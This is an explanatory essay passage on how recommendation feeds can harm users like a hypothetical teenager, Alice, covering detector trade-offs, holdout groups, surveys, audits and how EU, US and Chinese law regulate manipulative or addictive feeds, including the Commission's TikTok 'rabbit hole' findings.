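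In a simulation with MovieLens ratings, harmful films made up 9.2% of ordinary recommendations. RankAid cut this to zero for users a little over halfway up the vulnerability scale. At the top of the scale, its ranking accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a loss of almost a third, which the researchers consider acceptable. But a language model labelled films as harmful based on their plot summaries, and both RankAid's formula and the test used those labels. The result therefore shows that the formula works as its designers intended, but not that it would make users feel better.

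RankAid also takes the user's vulnerability as given. A real platform would have to estimate it, and serious crises are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 of Sharely's million users are in danger and the company can choose between two detectors.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in danger it flags | 90% | 60% |
| Share of everyone else it flags | 2% | 0.2% |
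| People in danger it finds | 900 | 600 |
| People in danger it misses | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Chance that a flagged person is in danger | 4.3% | 23% |

The sensitive detector correctly classifies about 98% of the people who are safe, but about 22 of every 23 alarms are false because safe people far outnumber those at risk.

Choosing the sensitive detector over the strict one finds 300 more people in danger but raises about 18,000 more false alarms, or 60 for each extra person found. That trade-off is good if Sharely only makes the feed slightly more cheerful for a day, but it would be terrible if Sharely locked accounts or called the police. Even the mild action can do harm, since a grieving user may lose videos that made her feel less alone. Missing someone in danger could contribute to a death, though changing the feed wouldn't save everyone the detector finds.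 Sharely could therefore use the sensitive detector for gentle actions and have a trained person review a case before doing anything drastic.

### Tests before launch

Before releasing a new ranking, a company can run it on simulated users and on test accounts that linger on sad videos, then try it on a small share of real users. Such tests can catch hazards somebody has already thought of, including Alice's. They are much worse at showing how users will behave once they have adapted to the ranking, which was the problem with Facebook's 2018 change. Outsiders can't run these tests because they don't have the unreleased software.

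A company can pass its own tests by setting an easy standard. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the risk reports that Meta and TikTok publish in Europe with internal documents from American lawsuits. Plaintiffs released most of these documents, many are undated, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to respond. According to one document, Meta allowed ranking changes to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but by only 0.1% for users in general. If that limit applied to each change separately, a hundred changes in a year could all pass and together make safety for teenagers as much as 27% worse by the same measure.

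### Control groups that last a year

A long-running control group can reveal this kind of accumulation. Many platforms already keep a *holdout group*, whose members don't get the design changes that everyone else gets. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms run one for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. Such a group gives a baseline for judging Sharely's latest changes, because it shows what happened to similar people who didn't get them.

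A test needs very large groups to detect a rare harm. Suppose 10% of the control group say the feed makes them feel worse, and a year of changes raises this to 11% among everyone else. By a standard calculation, about 15,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the changes instead raised the rate of a crisis from 0.1% to 0.11%, each group would need about 1.6 million people. Moehring and colleagues suggest including extra people from higher-risk groups, such as minors and the heaviest users, which would make rare harms easier to detect.

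Another limitation of a holdout group is that it compares this year's feed with last year's, so it will show no difference if both lead people like Alice into despair equally often. Meta and Twitter have run more informative holdouts, in which some users went for years without advertisements or without a personalised feed.

Only the platform can run such a control group, and it can skew the results in its favor. If it stops retraining the software that serves the group, the group's feed gets worse and the new one looks like an improvement. An auditor would therefore have to inspect both systems.

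### Asking people how they are

Surveys can detect harm that doesn't show in behaviour, such as regret. Chapman and Steinberg cite from the litigation a survey of Instagram users in nine countries, in which 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they liked. Outside researchers can ask such questions, but usually only the platform can match the answers to what each person saw.

A survey of current users could make an app look healthier than it is, because the people worst affected may already have left. In TikTok's own research, half of former users cited managing their time as an issue. Moehring and colleagues also suggest asking older users about their experiences on the platform when they were younger. This could reveal regrets that a 14-year-old doesn't have yet, though memories may be unreliable.

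A company can satisfy a survey requirement without publishing the answers. Meta asked minors about bad experiences such as unwanted sexual advances, but the findings became public only through lawsuits.

### Limits and breaks

An exposure limit can detect repetition only for topics that someone has chosen to label. The platform has to run the limit because it needs to take effect while the person is scrolling.

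TikTok has something like Alice's limit, which it calls dispersion. It tries to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that may become a problem with repeated viewing. But TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates, as Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Its evidence about the remaining risk is the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so these counts don't show whether it works. The share of users who go over a stated limit each day would be much better evidence.

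Breaks are easy to provide in name only. Chapman and Steinberg report these figures on how many TikTok users had each tool in 2024 and early 2025:

| Tool | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Daily screen-time reminder, on by default | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | about 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

Giving users a tool for taking breaks doesn't mean they will use it. In an internal TikTok study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the video telling them to take a break. Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use Instagram's optional break reminder, and only 0.4% turned it on.

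TikTok also limited how well its tools could work. According to the litigation documents, its leadership would accept a fall of up to 5% in time spent among minors and excessive users, which is about 12 minutes a day for a teenager who spends four hours on the app. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) described the time-management tools as easy to dismiss and called for effective breaks, including at night. A break would probably help Alice more when she reached the limit on despair videos than after a fixed number of minutes.

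### Minors

Separate figures for minors can reveal harm that an average across all users hides. According to one internal Meta presentation, bullying, self-injury and violent content were each more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. Platforms can produce such figures routinely, but outsiders mostly have to open accounts posing as teenagers.

Minors also need different defaults, because they are less able to regulate their own use. Moehring and colleagues would give them a feed designed for their long-term benefit, or one without personalisation if the company doesn't know what benefits them.

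These protections can fail if they depend on the age a user enters. TikTok's risk report defines "Younger Users" as those with a declared age of 13 to 17, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 30 falls outside the category. Optional parental controls can also protect hardly anyone, even if they look impressive in a report. In March 2025, 0.38% of young Instagram users in the United States were enrolled in parental supervision.

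### Reports of harm

Incident reports can catch severe cases that are too rare to show up in a survey or a control group. Anyone can file one, including relatives, doctors and the company's own staff. Amnesty International learned about the effects of TikTok's feed partly from young people and bereaved parents.

The usual "report this video" button wouldn't address Alice's problem, because no single video is at fault. She would need a way to report the feed itself. Sharely would then have to keep a record of what it had shown her and find out which part of the loop had failed: the goal, the action, the model or the feedback.

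Companies tend to publish counts of removed content instead. Meta reported that it removed 6.8 million pieces of suicide, self-injury and eating-disorder content from Facebook in early 2025 and found 98.9% of them proactively. That percentage covers only the content Meta removed, so it excludes everything that nobody found. A platform could similarly report closing every complaint within a day without having changed anything.

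### Auditors from outside

Researchers can run test accounts without the platform's help. Jamie and colleagues used 30, each scrolling through 40 videos a day for a week in January 2026. This method is good at isolating what the software responds to, because the researchers control everything the account does. Mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them for longer, and 16–20% for accounts that watched every video for the same few seconds. These figures include supportive videos, and test accounts can't show whether a real person would have felt worse.

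The difference also shows how a company could get a flattering audit. It could commission one in which the test accounts never linger on anything, and truthfully report less than half the exposure found with accounts that do. The company might also learn to recognise test accounts and show them safer content.

Volunteers can donate records of what they actually watched to researchers, who can then look for long runs of videos about despair and ask the volunteers how they felt. But people in crisis may be unlikely to volunteer, and without a control group it is hard to tell whether the feed made someone sad or a sad person chose the videos. If the records come from the platform's own download tool, the company can leave out videos that it recommended but the person skipped, and still comply with the request.

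An auditor with direct access to a platform's systems can answer the most questions, because they can examine control groups, internal surveys and rejected safety proposals. This access is also the hardest to get, partly because the findings could damage the owner's reputation, as Carroll and colleagues note. A company that agrees can still choose the auditor, the questions and the data. An auditor of Sharely should therefore be able to pick a thousand users at random from those who reached the despair limit last month, and check what the feed showed each of them next.

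## What does the law require of recommender systems?

Few companies would let an auditor look that closely unless the law made them. The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring this, mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Its strictest requirements apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, people count as users even if they only view or listen to what a service shows them, so those who scroll without clicking are included. Suppose that Sharely is that large and that Alice lives in Europe.

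### Five rules for Sharely's feed

Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Parliament's summary of the law calls such designs "dark patterns". Examples in the article include repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The ban covers influence that users can see, such as a repeated pop-up. It also covers unintended influence, since the preamble includes designs that distort choices either on purpose or in effect.

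The DSA doesn't define "manipulates", though, and it is unclear whether the order of posts is part of an "interface" in the way a button is. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and selling Alice a ticket may well be one of them.

Article 27 addresses secrecy by requiring all but the smallest platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, why those parameters matter, and any options for changing them. Sharely could comply by truthfully stating that it ranks posts by the user's past activity, the popularity of each post and the time of day, but Alice still wouldn't learn why the concert followed the photographs. Article 26 is stricter for advertisements. It requires that users can find out, directly from the advertisement, the main reasons it was targeted at them.

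Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, so a chronological feed of followed accounts would normally qualify. The requirement applies regardless of how good the profiled feed is.

Articles 34 and 35 are the broadest provisions. Every year the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to minors, elections and mental well-being, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Under the preamble, they should also consider content that is legal, and designs that "intentionally or unintentionally exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors". A foreseeable effect is enough even if it is unintended, which makes this standard very close to Graff's negligence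 view.

Finally, Article 40 lets approved researchers apply for a large platform's internal data to study these risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers could use Article 40 to request the results of Sharely's past experiments, but not to make Sharely run a new one.

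### Manipulation the law bans outright

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a prohibition that sounds as if it were written for feeds. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
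3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the ban, only subliminal techniques have to go unnoticed. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the passage of the preamble that explains the ban, also covers techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. If the other conditions were met, that would include the advertisements for baby products shown to Zaire, who knew why she was seeing them.

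In its guidelines, the Commission reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or "objectively aim" to do so, although the word seems to require intention. On this reading, a system can break the rule without anyone intending it to, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation by AI systems in support. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could give "purposefully" a stricter meaning.

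The last two conditions, distortion and significant harm, exclude most of what people complain about in feeds. Distortion has to go beyond minor influence or lawful persuasion. Authorities normally judge it by its effect on the average member of the targeted group, though they can look at a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts, and small harms can add up over time. Here is how the conditions might apply to Alice and to an invented user who hurts himself after a month of videos about despair.

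| Condition | Alice's concert tickets | A month of despair videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes, since a trained network arranged the feed | Yes |
| Manipulative technique | Arguable, because the Commission's examples include images that alter moods | Arguable, because Sharely would say the effect was incidental |
| Material distortion | Doubtful, since she thought it over and asked a friend | Plausible, especially if he was already unwell |
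| Significant harm | No | Yes |

So Alice's feed is almost certainly legal under the AI Act. Recital 29 also says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws shouldn't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The Commission concludes that the bans should be interpreted narrowly, partly because a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcing. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that an amending regulation of 2026 gave the Commission's AI Office new powers and added two prohibitions.

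The European rules therefore make different choices about the conditions that philosophers argue over.

| Rule | Must anyone intend the effect? | Must the influence be hidden? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative interfaces (DSA, Article 25) | No | No | No, impairing a free and informed decision is enough |
| Disclosure of parameters (DSA, Article 27) | No | The rule treats secrecy as the problem | No |
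| Systemic risks (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | No | No | A foreseeable risk is enough |
| Feed without profiling (DSA, Article 38) | No | No | No |
| Manipulative AI (AI Act, Article 5) | No, as the Commission reads it | Only if the technique is subliminal | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

Lawmakers had practical reasons not to make the rules depend on intention, since a regulator would then have to prove what people at Telos intended. None of the rules uses Klenk's test either. A platform may choose its ranking without caring whether users have any reason to act on it, as long as it makes the required disclosures, offers an alternative and limits the risks.

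### From a Dutch courtroom to TikTok's feed

The first important ruling on feeds without profiling came from a national court. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because these feeds were hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and users who picked one were soon returned to the profiled feed. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam held in urgent proceedings that this broke the DSA, partly because a choice that keeps resetting itself is a dark pattern. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and that EU regulators should handle such matters instead of national courts.

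The choice that Article 38 requires is of little use if the app keeps undoing it. In this case, Article 25 allowed the court to stop that without deciding whether the profiled feed itself manipulated anyone.

For the largest platforms, the main enforcer is the European Commission. It first investigates and may then issue *preliminary findings*, which set out the suspected breaches. The company can inspect the evidence, reply and offer changes. Only then can the Commission adopt a final decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge the decision in court. The first such fine was €120 million, for X in December 2025. The breaches were a misleading blue tick for paying users, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers, and none of them concerned X's ranking.

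In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations were addictive, and that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them on "autopilot". It wanted TikTok to change the app's basic design, including by phasing out infinite scroll and adapting the recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson calling this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform. The same article reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025. The maximum fine on that amount would be about $11 billion.

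In July 2026 the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta, alleging that design features of Instagram and Facebook encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). That month it also made another finding against TikTok, about the protection of minors' accounts.

The most important finding for recommender systems, issued on 6 November 2026, concerns the streams of videos about sadness or body image in TikTok's "For You" feed, which the Commission calls "rabbit holes". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules,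 such as ones from the "what I eat in a day" trend. They didn't need the exact algorithm, because they analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists and obtained internal documents. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare for them.

The Commission alleges that TikTok had itself noticed some of these risks but failed to analyse them properly or set up effective safeguards. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Above all, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

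This demand goes further than anything in the text of the DSA, because it concerns what the system is trained to optimize. Like survey-trained ranking, it wouldn't guarantee a good feed, but it would at least stop TikTok from treating every pause on a video as a request for more like it.

None of these findings against TikTok and Meta is a final decision, and the companies may still win or settle. The November finding was the fifth against TikTok under the DSA. The German group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the company has so far escaped far-reaching consequences, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The DSA allows temporary orders in urgent cases where users risk serious damage.

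### Could Alice get her money back?

Regulators act for the public, but Alice might prefer a remedy of her own. Karina Grisse, a legal scholar at the University of Cologne, examines what European private law offers in a chapter of Genovesi and colleagues' book. She starts from *private autonomy*, the right to shape one's legal relationships according to one's own will. She considers recommendations manipulative in three cases: when they secretly rest on criteria that users wouldn't expect, when they exploit an emotion detected at that moment, as in Alice's case, and when they use someone's troubles to offer unrequested relief, such as a loan to a person in debt.

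Contract law would hardly help her. Deception would be grounds to cancel the purchase, but nobody told her anything false. Even if Sharely had deceived her, her contract is with the ticket seller, which may not be responsible for what Sharely did. She might also have to show that she wouldn't have bought the tickets otherwise. Grisse thinks most people in her position would never find out they had been manipulated. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover leisure events on a fixed date, such as the concert.

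Consumer law also prohibits "undue influence", which it defines as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. Grisse argues that merely showing someone a product based on their mood doesn't apply pressure. This rule in effect uses the pressure account of manipulation, which doesn't fit Alice's feed.

Data protection law has gaps too. People click "agree" without reading, and a mood may not count as sensitive data. The DSA bans advertisements targeted through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health records, but Grisse thinks platforms can avoid the ban by inferring an illness from ordinary searches and purchases. That gap may be narrower than she suggests, because in 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveals sensitive information can count as sensitive.

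She therefore proposes new rules for all platforms, not only the largest. Platforms would have to show a short reason beside each recommendation and offer a feed without profiling. Commercial recommendations based on real-time emotion recognition would be illegal even with the user's consent, because consent given at registration doesn't protect users at the moment they are vulnerable. Offers that target a user's troubles would require a specific opt-in.

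These proposals would probably cover the concert advertisement, at least if Sharely's network counts as recognising emotions. They would not cover an evening of free videos, because Grisse is concerned with legal commitments and watching a video creates none. But what people lose to a feed is mostly time, so private law can't replace rules about the feed itself.

### American feeds for minors

The United States has no general law like the DSA, but several states restrict feeds for children. A 2024 California law forbids platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, meaning one that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Exceptions include search results and posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow, provided the platform doesn't use other information about the minor to rank them. From January 2027, companies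 must also take reasonable steps to determine which users are minors. New York passed a similar law in 2024, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

Under this approach, a regulator has to prove only that the ranking uses a prohibited kind of data, which avoids all the disputed conditions of manipulation (intention, secrecy, distortion and harm). But it poorly matches what people object to. Without a parent's permission, Sharely couldn't learn that a 15-year-old likes chess and show her more of it, but it could show her a chronological stream of extreme dieting videos from accounts she follows.

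### Is a feed speech or a product?

American platforms argue that such laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it compiles and curates other people's posts according to its own standards. The Court expressly left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave, without regard to independent content standards, a description that fits a pure engagement feed fairly well.

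In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the main part of California's law, though it did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court held that whether a feed counts as expression depends on the facts about that feed, and the industry group NetChoice couldn't establish those facts for all its members at once. A company therefore has a stronger free speech claim if it can show that its ranking reflects a judgement about what is worth seeing than if it says it only gives people what they click on.

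Liability cases also raise the question of whether curation is the platform's own speech. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued over the death of her ten-year-old daughter after the "For You" feed recommended a dangerous challenge to the girl. A federal appeals court reasoned that if curation is the platform's own speech, as *Moody* suggested, Section 230 doesn't protect it. In 2025 another appeals court disagreed in a case about Facebook, treating the sorting of posts as part of publishing them.

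Platforms can consistently claim that their recommendations are their own expression and that Section 230 protects them when they recommend other people's content. A newspaper's choice of readers' letters is its own expression even though other people wrote the letters, and Section 230 was meant to protect that sort of publisher. A better objection than inconsistency is that lawmakers in 1996 can hardly have had in mind a system that picks a challenge video for one particular child.

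Plaintiffs have partly avoided this dispute by bringing product liability claims, which target the app's design rather than any post. In 2023 the federal judge handling a large group of such cases let claims about weak parental controls go ahead, but held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. If it survives the appeals, the jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles will show that plaintiffs can win on negligent design. TikTok has settled a case in Alabama, but according to Martin, Commission officials said that settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

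### China's rules

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Providers must tell users that the service uses an algorithm and publish its basic principles and purpose. They must let users switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. They may not use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The rules also include special protections for minors, the elderly and delivery workers.

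On paper, a Chinese Alice has more control than a European one, since she could delete a tag such as "goes out when bored", and she would have that control on every service, not just the largest. But the same rules require providers to promote "mainstream values" and forbid them to manipulate lists of trending topics. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. The fines are small, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, though officials can also suspend a service's updates.

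Benn and Lazar feared that a government with power over feeds would be even worse than a company with that power, and China's rules show how easily regulation can combine protection with control. A state can ban addictive ranking without deciding which opinions people see, but once officials can inspect and correct a ranking for one purpose, they need only a new instruction to do so for another.

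### Do such rules restrict speech?

European rules also affect speech, even though they don't remove content. If TikTok has to break up runs of videos about depression, someone who makes honest ones will reach fewer people, and some viewers will miss them. Commission officials are right that the case isn't about removing content, but their answer is incomplete because videos on a feed with millions of others depend mostly on recommendations to be seen.

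The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. A rule against relying on viewing time applies equally to videos about sadness, football and politics, but a rule that limits videos about sadness requires someone to decide which legal subjects are bad for people in quantity. That is closer to censorship, even if well meant. The demand about explicit preferences is therefore the easier of the two November demands to defend. Exposure limits like Sharely's can still be justified for a few well-documented dangers, particularly if users can search for the videos and switch the limit off.

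### Too vague, or too precise?

Companies can't tell exactly what terms such as "materially distort", "significant harm" and "systemic risk" cover, so a cautious company may drop harmless features. The AI Act guidelines don't fully solve this, because they repeatedly call for case-by-case assessment. California's definition is much clearer, but it covers the chess feed and not the dieting videos. Lawmakers can hardly avoid this trade-off between clarity and accuracy, since nobody has a precise definition of manipulation.

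EU lawmakers can add specific rules to the general ones. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Martin reports that, according to officials, the TikTok investigation directly inspired this proposal. The ban may not cover Meta's Reels, which already combине engagement signals with survey predictions. The Digital Fairness Act was still forthcoming in November 2026, when Isola wrote that it might require traders to give consumers effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Both acts need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

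### Does the law reward paperwork?

This complaint applies most obviously to the risk assessments. TikTok's report for 2025 groups extended use, repeated exposure and social comparison under "Online Engagement Risks" and gives them a single set of ratings. Isola notes that the risk is rated "Medium-High" before TikTok's safeguards are counted and "Medium" after. These labels don't show how often the feed leads a user from one sad video to a long series of them, or whether it does so more often for minors.

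The paperwork was of some use, however. The Commission's case rests partly on risks that TikTok had written down, and the DSA obliges platforms to keep the documents and test data behind their assessments. In America, too, company records can reveal what outsiders would not otherwise know. In August 2026 US senators demanded answers from TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after his feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal review had found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

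A stronger form of the complaint is that assessments replace action. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. A 13-year-old who joined the app that month was 15 or 16 when the Commission published its finding on rabbit holes, and TikTok still had the right to reply before anyone could order it to change the feed.
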